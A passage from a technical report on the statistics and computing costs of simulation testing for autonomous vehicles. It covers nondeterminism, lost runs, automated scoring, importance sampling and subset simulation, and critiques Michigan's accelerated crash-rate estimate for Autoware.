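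The choice of machine also affects the price. The Clemson simulations used an average of 4.5 processor cores and 2.6 gigabytes of graphics memory each at their peak. The small AWS machine has enough graphics memory for eight of them, but its four vCPUs are too few for even one. Holori's *AWS g6.24xlarge Price* (2026) lists a machine with 96 vCPUs and four L4 cards at $6.68 an hour in August. With 75% of its vCPUs in use, it could run 16 simulations at $0.42 each per hour, which would reduce the cost of 275 million real-time miles to $5.7 million. This optimistically treats a vCPU as equal to one of Clemson's cores, and the saving disappears if it takes two vCPUs to match one core.

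Storage costs depend on what data the tester keeps. If the positions of all road users take up 20 kilobytes per simulated second, storing them for 275 million miles would take about one petabyte, or a million gigabytes. Images from six cameras, each producing ten half-megabyte images a second, would add about 1,500 petabytes. Zoox stored tens of petabytes on AWS for all its work.

Testers can keep the positions for every run, but images only for failures and a random sample. They can also move old logs to a cheaper storage tier, where reading them usually takes longer or incurs a fee each time. Applied Intuition says that labelling and tiering data cut its customers' storage costs by about half. If a run is exactly repeatable, testers can delete its images and regenerate them when needed.

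### Cheaper machines that the owner can take back

Cloud companies sell spare capacity at a discount but can reclaim it at any time. AWS calls these spot machines. DoiT's *AWS EC2 g6.xlarge*, a price tracker, lists the small machine at $0.35 to $0.53 an hour, a discount of 34% to 56%, with a disruption rate above 20%. At the June spot price of $0.43, 275 million real-time miles would cost $5.9 million instead of $11 million.

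Applied Intuition reports a larger saving of 75% from using spot machines for large workloads, and a saving of 30% from moving interrupted simulations to other machines. These are the vendor's own figures from 2024. The 75% saving exceeds any discount listed for the small L4 machine, and the two savings may overlap, so the figures are not a reliable basis for a tester's budget.

Longer runs are more likely to be interrupted. If a machine has a 5% chance per hour of being reclaimed, a 20-second run has about a 0.03% chance of interruption, while one of Waymo's 11-hour lorry journeys, simulated in real time, has about a 43% chance. The tester can restart a short run with the same seed. For a long run, the tester saves checkpoints, which are copies of the simulation's state from which it can resume. With a checkpoint every ten minutes, an interruption loses an average of five minutes of simulation.

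A checkpoint has to include the driving software's internal memory, the positions of the traffic and the state of the random-number generator. Otherwise the vehicle may drive differently when the simulation resumes, much as Apollo needed a longer stopping distance when a test began partway through braking.

### When a busy machine changes the driving

In some simulators, the simulated clock keeps running while the driving software computes its next command. If the machine is overloaded, the command arrives late and the car brakes late, so a cut-in that would otherwise end safely can end in a crash.

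Machine load can alter results even when the simulator advances in fixed time steps. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) ran six CARLA scenarios 1,000 times each with vehicles following preset paths. The vehicles strayed from their average paths by up to 59 centimetres. When the machine was no more than 75% loaded and the tester ignored everything after the first collision, the deviation stayed below one centimetre. A few repeats might not have shown the problem, because in an early trial 997 of 1,000 runs were practically identical and the other three were off by more than ten centimetres.

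In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin examined whether such differences alter test results. They ran 220 CARLA scenarios ten times each with the same driving software, and in 96 scenarios the violations differed between runs. In one cut-in scenario, the other car sometimes got ahead of the ADS before changing lanes, which led to a severe collision, and sometimes stayed behind, which led to a milder one. Violations also included behavior such as driving too slowly, so not all 96 scenarios switched between a crash and no crash.

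Nearly all the CARLA runs began to differ within the first three observations, which suggests the cause is how the simulator starts up. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator with different driving software, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios gave varying results.

Purely random variation makes faults harder to reproduce but doesn't bias a crash rate averaged over many runs. The rate can become biased when the variation depends on the scenario. Heavy traffic takes more computing, so an overloaded machine will delay the software most in the situations where a delay is most dangerous.

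The usual remedy is lockstep timing, which pauses the simulated clock while the driving software computes and so also hides the software's own slowness. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) puts the delay back by making the software miss some of its turns. The number of decisions it skips is

n = max(0, int(t/Δt) − 1)

where t is the computing time, Δt is the simulator's time step and int rounds down. If the software takes 0.13 seconds and a step is 0.05 seconds, it skips one decision, and the car keeps its previous command for two steps. With this correction, the driving program VAD scored 25% lower than its published benchmark result, while a lighter program, TCP, scored about the same.

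The correction has two weaknesses. It rounds a delay of 0.13 seconds to 0.10, and it measures computing time on the test server, so a busy server can again change how the vehicle drives. Recording delays on the vehicle's own computer and reproducing them in the simulator would avoid the second problem.

The order of messages can vary too. Crane and Nanduri (2025) explain in *Why Deterministic Execution in ADAS Middleware Matters* that when two parts of the driving software send messages at the same moment, a third may receive them in either order. Their employer, Applied Intuition, sells software that fixes the order in advance and makes each part wait its turn. Different types of machine can also round numbers differently, so a tester who sends jobs to whichever type is cheapest should first run the same few hundred scenarios on each type and compare the results.

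Fixed seeds make the random choices repeatable, but each run needs its own seed. If 1,000 machines all use the same 1,000 seeds on the same scenario, only 1,000 of the million runs are different. If none fail, the results support an upper limit on the failure rate of 3 in 1,000 rather than 3 in a million.

In some simulators, fixing the seed does not fix everything that happens in a run. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) reports that CARLA's pedestrians move differently even when the seed is the same. CARLA also does not record how many pedestrians and vehicles it placed in the scene. The tester should log these counts separately, since a missing pedestrian makes the test easier to pass.

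### Runs that never finish

Suppose a campaign of a million runs loses 1% of them, and the other 990,000 contain 99 failures. The measured failure rate is 1 in 10,000. The true rate for the whole million depends on what would have happened in the 10,000 lost runs:

| Share of lost runs that would have failed | Total failures | Failures per 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000, like the rest | 100 | 1 |
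| 1% | 199 | 2 |
| 10% | 1,099 | 11 |
| All | 10,099 | 101 |

The lost runs could therefore include about 100 times as many failures as the tester counted. In general, if a tester counts F failures and loses L of N runs, the share of runs that failed is between F/N and (F + L)/N. The upper figure counts every lost run as a failure, which is very pessimistic but requires no assumption about why the runs were lost.

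Lost runs are likely to be harder than average. Ito and Azumi's scenarios took an average of 111 seconds of computing time with one other vehicle and 155 seconds with 16, so a limit of 130 seconds per job would probably cut off many more of the heavy-traffic runs. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* mentions a CARLA run that took over two hours to simulate a few minutes. If a simulator breaks down while computing a collision, the tester loses a run that needed to be counted. It is safer to limit the simulated time and allow enough computing time for the slowest scenarios.

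Investigating a sample of the lost runs can greatly lower the upper limit. If the tester picks 300 of the 10,000 lost runs at random, completes them on larger machines and finds no failures, they can be 95% confident that at most 1% of the lost runs would have failed. The worst case then falls from 101 failures per 10,000 runs to about 2. If five of the 300 still don't finish and are counted as failures, the worst case is about 4.5 per 10,000. These limits cover only the uncertainty about the lost runs, not the chance variation in the 99 failures.

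Losing even one run can greatly increase the number of runs needed to support a claim based on no failures. Showing that an ADS fails in at most one scenario in a million takes 3 million runs without a failure. If one run is lost and counted as a failure, the requirement rises to 4.7 million.

Ito and Azumi report their timeouts separately, so readers can correct for them. In one of their experiments, data from roadside sensors reduced collisions from 39 in 50 runs to 20 in 50, but two of the 50 runs with that data timed out. Even if both count as collisions, the rate falls from 78% to 44%.

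Testers need to set a rule for retries in advance. Repeating a run with the same scenario and seed is reasonable after a machine failure. But many software teams also automatically rerun any failed test and accept a pass on the second attempt. If an ADS crashes in 2% of close cut-ins and repeated runs vary independently, this practice would cut the recorded crash rate to 0.04%.

Discarding tests with inconsistent results creates a similar problem. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that 1% to 5% of its tests sometimes passed and sometimes failed, and left them out of its dataset. That is sensible for training a program on clear examples, but in an estimate of the crash rate it would remove cases in which the vehicle crashes some of the time.

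### Scoring a million runs

No one can watch a million simulations, so a program has to decide which ones deserve attention. Small errors in that program matter when failures are rare. Suppose the ADS crashes in 100 of a million runs. The scorer detects 95 of the crashes but also raises a false alarm in 0.1% of the safe runs:

| | Crashes | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 998,900 |

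Counting every flagged run as a crash would overestimate the crash rate elevenfold. Engineers can remove the false alarms in about 91 hours by spending five minutes on each flagged run, but they would not find the five missed crashes, which are among nearly a million unflagged runs. Checking 1,000 unflagged runs at random would almost certainly miss all five.

A better check is to give the scorer known crashes. If it detects 299 out of 299, the tester can be 95% confident that it misses at most 1% of similar crashes. The known crashes should include light contacts and odd angles, since a scorer that detects every head-on collision may still miss a scraped mirror. Even contact detection is not completely reliable. Osikowicz and colleagues point to a known fault in CARLA's collision detector, which may explain some of the variation in their results.

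Judging whether a manoeuvre was too aggressive is harder than detecting a crash. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) describes an AI "Critic" that looks for unsafe, illegal and uncomfortable driving, both on the road and in simulation. The Critic examines millions of road miles a week and tens of billions of simulated miles, though it is unclear whether the second figure is also weekly. Engineers concentrate on the most complex cases.

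Some automated review is unavoidable at that scale. With one false alarm per 1,000 miles, 10 billion miles would produce 10 million false alarms, and reviewing each for five minutes would take over 800,000 hours. Waymo says that without a robust critic, its driving software would risk "grading its own homework". But the company built both the Critic and the driving software, and it gives no error rates for the Critic. If the two learned from similar data, they could make the same errors, such as misjudging how close a cyclist is, and the Critic would then approve the driving software's mistakes.

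Human reviewers make mistakes too. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* warns that experts' verdicts depend on their experience and can be subjective. If two people judged some of the same runs without knowing the software version or the scorer's result, it would at least show how often they disagree.

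## Estimating rare crash rates with fewer runs

Even if every run finishes and the scorer makes no mistakes, a campaign may contain too few crashes to give a useful estimate of the crash rate. Testers can get more crashes from the same number of runs by simulating dangerous situations more often and then correcting the estimate for this oversampling. This method can reduce the number of runs needed by a factor of thousands, but it can also produce a precise estimate that is half the true rate.

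### The cost of plain random sampling

If a tester draws n scenarios at random from the operational distribution and the ADS crashes in k of them, the estimated probability of a crash per scenario is k/n. When the true probability is p, the standard error of this estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative standard error, which for rare crashes is close to

1/√(np)

Here np is the expected number of crashes. A relative standard error of 10% therefore requires 100 crashes, or about 100/p runs. This is close to the 96 failures needed to measure a rate to within 20% at 95% confidence.

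Suppose aggressive cut-ins occur once in 10,000 encounters with other vehicles, 1% of those cut-ins end in a crash, and the ADS never crashes otherwise. Then p is one in a million, and the tester needs 100 million runs. At 20 seconds per run, one machine would take 63 years. Only about 10,000 of the runs would contain an aggressive cut-in, and all the crashes would occur in those runs.

### Importance sampling

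In importance sampling, the tester draws scenarios from a different distribution, q(x), in which the dangerous ones are more common. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the probability of failure unchanged:

θ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx = ∫ I(x) [Op(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx

The ratio in brackets is the weight, w(x). A scenario that the tester runs 5,000 times as often as it occurs on the road gets a weight of 1/5,000. The estimate is the total weight of the failures divided by the number of runs:

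θ̂ = (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) w(xᵢ)

On average this equals θ, provided q gives some chance to every scenario in which the ADS can fail. The variance is

Var(θ̂) = (1/n) × [∫ I(x) w(x) Op(x) dx − θ²]

Only scenarios that end in failure contribute to the integral, so the estimate is precise when those scenarios have small weights. The ideal sampling distribution q would draw only failures, in proportion to how often they occur on the road, and the estimate would have zero variance. Testers would need to know every failure in advance to build this distribution, so they have to guess which situations are dangerous.

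In the example, the tester guesses correctly and makes half the runs aggressive cut-ins:

| | Aggressive cut-ins | Other encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Share on the road | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| Share of runs | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight | 0.0002 | 2.0 |
| Chance of a crash | 1% | 0 |

The number of runs follows in three steps:

1. Each run has a 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 chance of being a crash, and each crash counts as 0.0002. The average is 0.005 × 0.0002, or one in a million, as it should be.
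2. The variance of a single run is 0.005 × 0.0002² − (10⁻⁶)², or about 1.99 × 10⁻¹⁰. Divided by the square of the true rate, that is 199.
3. For a relative standard error of 10%, 199/n must equal 0.01, so n is 19,900.

About 20,000 runs therefore replace 100 million, and one machine can finish them in under five days.

### Crashes where the tester did not look

Suppose that ordinary encounters also cause one crash per million, through a fault that nobody suspects, so the true rate is two per million. The 20,000 runs include 10,000 ordinary encounters, which together have about a 1% chance of producing a crash. In the other 99% of campaigns, the tester sees around 100 crashes, all in aggressive cut-ins, and reports a rate of one per million with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.2.

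The other 1% of campaigns overestimate the crash rate. A single ordinary crash has a weight of 2, which adds 2/20,000, or 100 per million, to the estimate, so the tester reports about 101 per million, 50 times the true rate. The estimate is still unbiased, meaning that its average over all campaigns equals the true rate (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 101 = 2 per million). But a developer runs the campaign only once and will probably get an estimate that is too low.

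Measuring this vehicle's total crash rate with a 10% standard error would take 50 million runs using the same half-and-half split, as many as plain random sampling. Even the best split would need about 25 million. The original example needed 5,000 times fewer runs only because its ordinary encounters never led to a crash.

A more careful report would give the crash rates for the two kinds of encounter separately. Aggressive cut-ins cause about one crash per million encounters. Ordinary encounters produced no crashes in 10,000 runs, so the 95% upper bound on their contribution is about 300 crashes per million.

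### Checking for uneven weights

A few heavily weighted crashes can dominate an estimate. The usual check is the effective sample size, the number of independent runs that would carry as much information as the runs actually made. When the weights differ, a common approximation is

(Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

For a crash rate, the effective size is best calculated from the crashes alone. A hundred crashes with equal weights have an effective size of 100. In the unlucky campaign above, 100 crashes have a weight of 0.0002 each and one has a weight of 2, so the effective size is 1.02. Those 101 crashes provide about as much information as a single crash would.

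Testers can also check what share of the estimate comes from the crash with the largest weight (99% here) and plot the estimate as runs accumulate to see whether it jumps. The average weight over all runs, including safe ones, should be close to 1. If it is much lower, q rarely produces scenarios that are common on the road.

All of these checks pass in the 99% of campaigns that miss the ordinary crashes. The crashes have equal weights, the average weight is 1, and the estimate stabilizes. Checks based on the crashes a campaign produced can't detect a kind of crash it never produced. Only the upper bound on ordinary encounters indicates the problem.

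Weights become uneven much faster when the tester changes the traffic repeatedly within a run, because the run's weight is the product of the ratios at every change. Suppose a dangerous manoeuvre has a natural chance of 1 in 10,000 at each of 50 moments, and the tester raises it to 1 in 10. A run without the manoeuvre has a weight of 193, while a run with one has a weight of 0.17. It is therefore better to change the traffic as seldom as possible.

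### Reaching a crash in stages

Subset simulation doesn't require the tester to know in advance which situations are dangerous. It breaks one very rare event into several moderately rare ones, using a measure of how close each run came to a crash:

1. Run 1,000 scenarios drawn from the operational distribution and record the smallest time to collision in each.
2. Keep the 100 closest calls. If the mildest of them reached 3 seconds, the chance of getting that close is about 1 in 10.
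3. Make small random changes to these 100 scenarios to build a new set of 1,000, all at 3 seconds or less. Accept or reject each change by a rule that keeps common scenarios common. After a rejection, count the old scenario again.
4. Keep the 100 closest calls in the new set, which might all be below 1.8 seconds, and repeat.
5. Stop when at least 100 of the 1,000 scenarios are crashes, then multiply the proportions from all the stages.

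Six stages, each with a probability of 1 in 10, give a combined probability of 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Each new set can reuse the 100 scenarios it started from, so the total is about 5,500 runs. If the runs within each stage were independent, the relative standard error would be √(6 × 9/1,000), or 23%, and reducing it to 10% would take about 30,000 runs. In practice, the scenarios in later stages resemble the ones they came from, so the tester needs more runs.

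A related method, multilevel splitting, copies a run partway through. When the time to collision falls below 3 seconds, the simulator saves its state and continues from there several times with different random numbers. The method suits simulators with a lot of randomness, but the saved state has to include the driving software's internal memory, as with checkpoints on rented machines.

Both methods depend on near misses leading gradually to crashes. If the unsuspected fault makes the ADS accelerate into a car it was following at a comfortable distance, nearby scenarios without the fault will look safe, and the first stage will probably discard them. Later stages will then consist almost entirely of cut-ins. The tests by Li, Sifakis and colleagues, in which most of the autopilots crashed in a situation easier than one they had handled, suggest this is a realistic concern.

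### Turning a search for failures into a rate

An adaptive search uses the results so far to choose the next scenario. Zhou's search, for example, produced a crash in 23% of its runs. The tester can't convert that figure into a crash rate on the road without knowing how likely the program was to pick each scenario, and that likelihood changed after every run.

Some programs draw each new scenario at random from a distribution that they update during testing. If the program saves that distribution at every step, the tester can weight each run by Op(x) divided by the probability density from which the scenario was drawn. This doesn't work for a program that always picks the most dangerous-looking candidate, because the scenarios it passed over had no chance of selection.

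It is usually simpler to leave the search runs out of the estimate and use the search's findings to design a new sample. Suppose 1% of aggressive cut-ins end in a crash, and a search finds crashes only when the gap is under 7 metres and the closing speed is high, which is true of one in 20 of these cut-ins. If all the crashes are in that group, its crash rate is 20%. Measuring that rate with a relative standard error of 10% takes 400 runs, instead of the 10,000 needed for all aggressive cut-ins. The other 19 in 20 still need some runs, in case the search missed crashes there.

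### Other ways to reduce testing

Researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt reviewed ten ways to reduce the road driving needed to measure residual risk, the failure rate that remains after testing and repair. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, concluded that none was free of substantial shortcomings and that none could fully replace road testing. The supplier Continental funded the work, and the reviewers describe their ratings as subjective. Six of the ten are closest to the methods above:

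| Approach | How it saves driving | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Split harm into steps | Count dangerous behaviour, then multiply by the chance that it causes harm | The steps may depend on one another |
| Split dangerous behaviour into steps | Measure the trigger and the response separately | Data from an older system may not apply |
| Use redundancy | Give each independent sensor channel an easier target | Channels may fail together |
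| Drive demanding routes | Seek out trouble, then reweight | Describing a route takes too many parameters |
| Extrapolate from near misses | Fit a curve to the closest calls | The result depends on how the tester measures closeness |
| Reuse old recordings | Convert them to what new sensors would have seen | No published method |

The other four are scenario-based testing, accepting less certainty, evaluating results as they arrive, and using prior evidence. The survey leaves out control variates, which use results that are easy to obtain to reduce the noise in results that are harder to obtain.

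Choosing demanding routes for test drives would be a form of importance sampling on real roads. Betschinske and colleagues found no one who had done this with proper weights, so they call the idea hypothetical. They are more hopeful about extrapolating from near misses. One research group used that method to predict collision rates that agreed with traffic statistics, with much less driving than a standard test would need.

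The cut-in example treated the frequency of aggressive cut-ins as exactly known. Separating the trigger from the response makes it possible to account for uncertainty in that frequency. The tester might have recorded 96 aggressive cut-ins in 960,000 encounters on the road, while 100 of 10,000 simulated ones ended in a crash. Betschinske and colleagues describe a rule for combining two such measurements. The chances of error add up, so two bounds at 97.5% confidence give a combined bound with at least 95% confidence. Here the upper bounds are about 1.2 aggressive cut-ins per 10,000 encounters and a crash in 1.2% of those cut-ins, which multiply to an upper bound of about 1.5 crashes per million encounters. More simulation would tighten only the bound on the share of cut-ins that end in a crash.

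### Michigan's accelerated tests, 2017 to 2023

The University of Michigan has worked on importance sampling for automated vehicles for about a decade. In 2017, Michigan Engineering's *Advancing road-readiness testing of self-driving cars* described a method that could evaluate dangerous situations 300 to 100,000 times faster, so that 1,000 test miles would be equivalent to between 300,000 and 100 million ordinary miles. The researchers had analysed 25.2 million miles of driving by nearly 3,000 vehicles.

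The evaluation covered only two situations, one in which the automated vehicle followed a human driver and one in which a human driver merged in front of it. The accelerated simulations were checked against other simulations. The cut-in example shows how acceleration can save so many runs, and how those savings can disappear when the vehicle has another way to crash.

The announcement also says it would take 11 billion miles to prove with 80% confidence that a vehicle is 90% safer than human drivers. This seems to misstate Kalra and Paddock's calculation, in which driving 11 billion miles gives an 80% chance of detecting a 20% improvement.

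Later versions simulated whole streets of traffic instead of single manoeuvres. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, reported that "sparse but adversarial adjustments" to normal traffic could greatly reduce the required test miles without biasing the result. Keeping the adjustments sparse also limits how uneven the weights become. In a 2023 *Nature* paper, the same group used reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, to decide when the other vehicles should drive adversarially. *TeraSim* cites these two papers for a speed-up of 1,000 to 100,000 times.

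In October 2026 the group published a two-part study. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the method, which comes from the 2021 paper. *Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to Autoware Universe. An earlier preprint with the same main title (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) has the same crash estimate and explains more of the settings.

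### Building traffic that crashes at the human rate

The test takes place in a simulated copy of Mcity, the university's test track, which has six junctions with traffic lights, three roundabouts and a short stretch of main road. According to the 2025 preprint, the simulated drivers follow one another using a standard formula fitted to recordings of real driving, and change lanes using another standard model. These models don't produce crashes on their own, so the researchers had to add driver mistakes.

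At each time step, every simulated vehicle has a small chance of ignoring one of its six nearest neighbours for a while. Vehicles can also overlook traffic lights and signs. These lapses produce dangerous cut-ins, red-light running and failures to give way. The researchers then adjust how often the lapses occur until the simulated crashes match real ones:

1. For each type of lapse i, estimate how much it contributes to each type of crash k. Call this Aₖᵢ.
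2. Choose a multiplier Iᵢ for each lapse, between 0.5 and 2. The predicted rate of crash type k is then Σ Aₖᵢ Iᵢ.
3. Pick the multipliers that minimise the total difference between predicted and real rates.
4. Run the simulation again and repeat, because crashes are only roughly proportional to lapses.

As an invented example, suppose ignoring the car ahead causes 1.0 rear-end and 0.2 junction crashes per million miles, and ignoring a red light causes 0.5 junction crashes. The real rates are 1.5 for rear-end crashes and 0.9 for junction crashes. Multiplying the first lapse by 1.5 gives 1.5 rear-end and 0.3 junction crashes, and multiplying the second by 1.2 gives the remaining 0.6 junction crashes.

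After calibration, the simulated drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records for 2016 to 2021. The mix of crash types was also close to that in Ann Arbor. Liu and colleagues say this confirms the simulation's fidelity, but it mainly shows that the calibration worked. According to the 2025 preprint, the researchers had calibrated the lapses with the same Michigan crash data. A stronger test would have been to predict crashes left out of the calibration, such as one year of crashes or all the roundabout crashes.

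Different mixes of driver mistakes could also produce the same three crashes per million miles among human-like drivers but very different crash rates around Autoware. Liu and colleagues cite recognition failures (41%) and bad decisions (33%) among the causes of real crashes, but their simulated drivers err only by failing to notice things. A driver who sees Autoware but misjudges the gap may behave differently from one who does not notice it. The researchers had no road data for checking the simulated speeds, traffic density or waits at traffic lights.

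### Picking the vehicle that causes trouble

At each time step, the program computes a value V(u) for every manoeuvre u that each nearby vehicle might make. V(u) is the manoeuvre's natural probability, P(u), multiplied by the chance that it would lead to a crash with the ADS. The sum of V(u) over all of one vehicle's manoeuvres is that vehicle's criticality, C. The program changes the behaviour of only the vehicle with the highest C, or of none if every C is zero.

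Suppose one car has a 1 in 100,000 chance of running a red light at this moment, and a 20% chance of causing a crash if it does. Its criticality is the product of the two, or two in a million. Another car has a 1 in 10,000 chance of drifting across the line, and a 1% chance of causing a crash if it does, so its criticality is one in a million. The program picks the car at the red light.

Liu and colleagues describe the chosen vehicle's new behaviour as a weighted average of its natural behaviour and the dangerous manoeuvres. Written as a formula, with ε between 0 and 1, that is

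q(u) = ε P(u) + (1 − ε) V(u)/C

The natural term is necessary because without it, manoeuvres that the program rates as harmless would never occur, and any crashes they caused would be missing from the estimate. The formula printed in both the 2025 and 2026 versions is ε × V(u)/C, with ε set to 3,000. Since V(u)/C adds up to 1, the printed probabilities add up to 3,000.

In the 2025 preprint, the researchers multiplied the natural probability of each predicted collision by 3,000, capping the result at 0.1 at junctions and 0.01 elsewhere. This seems a workable rule. In the example, the chance of running the red light rises from 1 in 100,000 to 3%. If the car runs it, the weight for that step is 1/3,000, and if it doesn't, the weight is 1.03. The weight of a lap is the product of the weights of all its steps.

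The program estimates the chance that a manoeuvre leads to a crash by using a model of a human driver in place of the ADS, so it can test any driving software without information about how the software works. But if the ADS would crash in a situation that a human would handle easily, the program does not classify the situation as dangerous and leaves the traffic at its natural rate. These crashes are as rare in the accelerated test as in a plain one, like the ordinary crashes in the cut-in example.

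### The estimate for Autoware

Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of the simulated track, each ending in a crash or a return to the start. After weighting, Liu and colleagues estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate of 3.00 per million miles. They give no crash count, mileage or confidence interval with this figure, so readers cannot calculate the effective sample size.

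The 3,500 laps took around 936 "wall-time hours" on multiple rented machines with 36 processor cores each. Wall time normally means elapsed time, however many machines are running, but this figure is probably the sum of each machine's hours, though the study doesn't state this. If it is a sum and each machine ran one lap at a time, a lap took about 16 minutes, which is reasonable for a slow simulation of a small track. If ten machines had each run for 936 hours, a lap would have taken 2.7 hours.

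*TeraSim* bases its higher crash rate on the same 936 hours but about 6,000 laps. The ratio of the test vehicle's crash rate to the human rate fell from over 2,200 to about 1,000 between the two versions, mostly because the human rate rose from 1.86 to 3.00 per million miles. The group doesn't explain the changes. It may have switched human rates because the new one is close to the national figure for crashed vehicles per mile, which is the fairer comparison for a single test vehicle.

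According to the 2025 preprint, the researchers also excluded laps in which the simulation or the ADS behaved abnormally, such as by getting stuck. If this was why the number of laps fell from 6,000 to 3,500, they discarded 42% of them. One of the main faults the researchers found was that Autoware could stop dead in a roundabout after another car edged in, which the developers fixed after the researchers reported it. On a real road, a car stuck in a roundabout might well be hit from behind, so excluding such laps could make Autoware look safer than it was.

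As in *TeraSim*, Autoware received exact data on the vehicles around it, so its crash rate excludes crashes caused by perception errors, while the human rate includes crashes caused by drivers who didn't look. The simulator also seems to count very light contacts, since its lowest severity class starts at a speed difference of zero. These problems make the ratio of 1,000 unreliable, but they are unlikely to explain most of such a large gap.

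### Autoware's driving test

The researchers also tested Autoware on 14 driving skills, such as responding to a cut-in or turning right. To pass a skill, it had to avoid a collision in every case, with three runs of each. Autoware passed six skills in both the 2025 and 2026 versions of the study, but not the same six. It crashed in 14 of 46 cut-in cases in 2025 and in none of 36 in 2026, but it failed unprotected left turns and roundabout merging in 2026 after passing both in 2025. The crash rate, laps and hours are identical in the two versions, so the researchers presumably repeated the skills test and kept the old crash estimate.

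Liu and colleagues convert a pass into a level of confidence by assuming that an ADS that passes one case will pass similar ones. They let an easy case represent a wider range of cases than a hard one. In the cut-in example, they set the chance of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero, an assumption that Li, Sifakis and colleagues found to be unsafe.

When a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, Autoware had a collision in a slightly higher proportion of low-risk runs (21 of 27) than high-risk runs (33 of 45). In the high-risk runs without a collision, it had passed before the pedestrian arrived.

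On the real track, a Tesla using Full Self-Driving passed all ten cases the researchers tried. If these had been a random sample, ten passes would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%. The researchers also ran Autoware in a real car among simulated traffic and saw crashes like those in the simulation. However, they again gave the software the positions of other vehicles directly, and they did not report a crash rate.

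### Measuring a much safer vehicle

Autoware crashed so often that the researchers hardly needed importance sampling. In the driving test, its free-flow speed was between 8 and 19 miles per hour. If the simulation ran in real time and Autoware averaged 15 miles per hour, 936 hours would cover about 14,000 miles. At 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, Autoware would crash about 42 times in ordinary simulated traffic. That is enough to measure its crash rate with a relative standard error of 15%, and this measurement would have been a useful check on the weighted estimate.

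A vehicle as safe as a human driver would have only a 4% chance of crashing in those 14,000 miles. Measuring its crash rate to within a 10% standard error would take 33 million miles of plain random sampling. To do it in 936 hours, the method would have to be about 2,400 times as efficient as random sampling. The group has claimed speed-ups in that range, but the Autoware test didn't require or demonstrate one.

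Missed crashes also distort the estimate much more for a safe vehicle. Suppose the human-driver model misses a fault that causes three crashes per million miles. Omitting those crashes would lower Autoware's estimated rate by only 0.1%. If a vehicle's other crashes also totaled three per million miles, the estimate would be half the true rate.

A more convincing test would take driving software that rarely crashes in the simulator and add a fault that causes crashes at a known rate, such as one per million miles in ordinary traffic. Researchers who didn't know about the fault could then run the accelerated test, and whoever added the fault could check whether their estimate included those crashes.

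## Repeated runs, new software versions and prior evidence

Like uneven weights, near-repetition can leave a campaign with much less information than its number of runs suggests. Developers often build a large campaign from a small set of recorded drives by varying each one, so that one cut-in at 7 metres becomes a thousand cut-ins at slightly different gaps and speeds. An ADS that copes easily with the original will probably cope with most of the variants too, so running them adds little evidence.

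### A million runs from 1,000 recordings

Suppose a tester draws k recordings at random from the operational distribution and runs m variants of each. A run scores 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, so each score has variance σ² = θ(1 − θ). Scores from different recordings are independent, but two scores from the same recording have correlation r.

1. The total score for one recording has a variance of mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ², because every pair of variants adds a covariance. This equals mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)r].
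2. Adding up k recordings multiplies the variance by k, and dividing by the km runs to get a failure rate divides it by (km)². The result is (σ²/km) × [1 + (m − 1)r].
3. Independent runs would have a variance of σ²/km. Statisticians call the extra factor, 1 + (m − 1)r, the design effect. Dividing the number of runs by it gives the effective sample size.

With 1,000 recordings, 1,000 variants of each, and a correlation of r = 0.1 between results from variants of the same recording, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.1 = 100.9. The million runs therefore give about as much information as 9,900 independent runs.

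| Recordings | Variants of each | Total runs | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 5,300 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 9,200 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 million | 9,900 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1 million | 92,000 |

The effective sample size can't exceed k/r, which is 10,000 for 1,000 recordings, however many variants the tester adds. Going from 100 variants per recording to 1,000 takes ten times as much computing and increases the effective sample size by 8%. Spreading the same million runs over 10,000 recordings makes it nine times as large.

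When failures are rare, r is close to the chance that a second variant of a recording fails if one already has. Suppose the ADS fails in 10% of the variants of a few hard recordings and never fails otherwise. A thousand variants of a hard recording would almost certainly include a failure. If 1,000 variants of each of 1,000 recordings produce no failures, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that at most 3 in 1,000 recordings are hard, so the failure rate is at most 300 per million runs. A tester who assumed the million runs were independent would report a bound of 3 per million. The bound also depends on how failures are spread across recordings. If the failure chance varies smoothly between recordings, following a beta distribution with the same r, the bound is about 70 per million.

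### Estimating the correlation

A tester can measure r with a pilot study. Suppose the tester runs ten variants of each of 1,000 recordings. The ADS fails in one variant for 68 of the recordings, in four variants for another 8, and in none for the remaining 924. That is 100 failures in 10,000 runs, a rate of 1%.

1. Each failed run has nine companions from the same recording, so the 100 failed runs have 900 companions, counting repeats.
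2. Only the eight recordings with four failures contain failed companions, and they contribute 8 × 4 × 3 = 96.
3. Companions of a failed run therefore fail 10.7% of the time, compared with 1% for all runs. The correlation is (0.107 − 0.01)/(1 − 0.01), or about 0.1.

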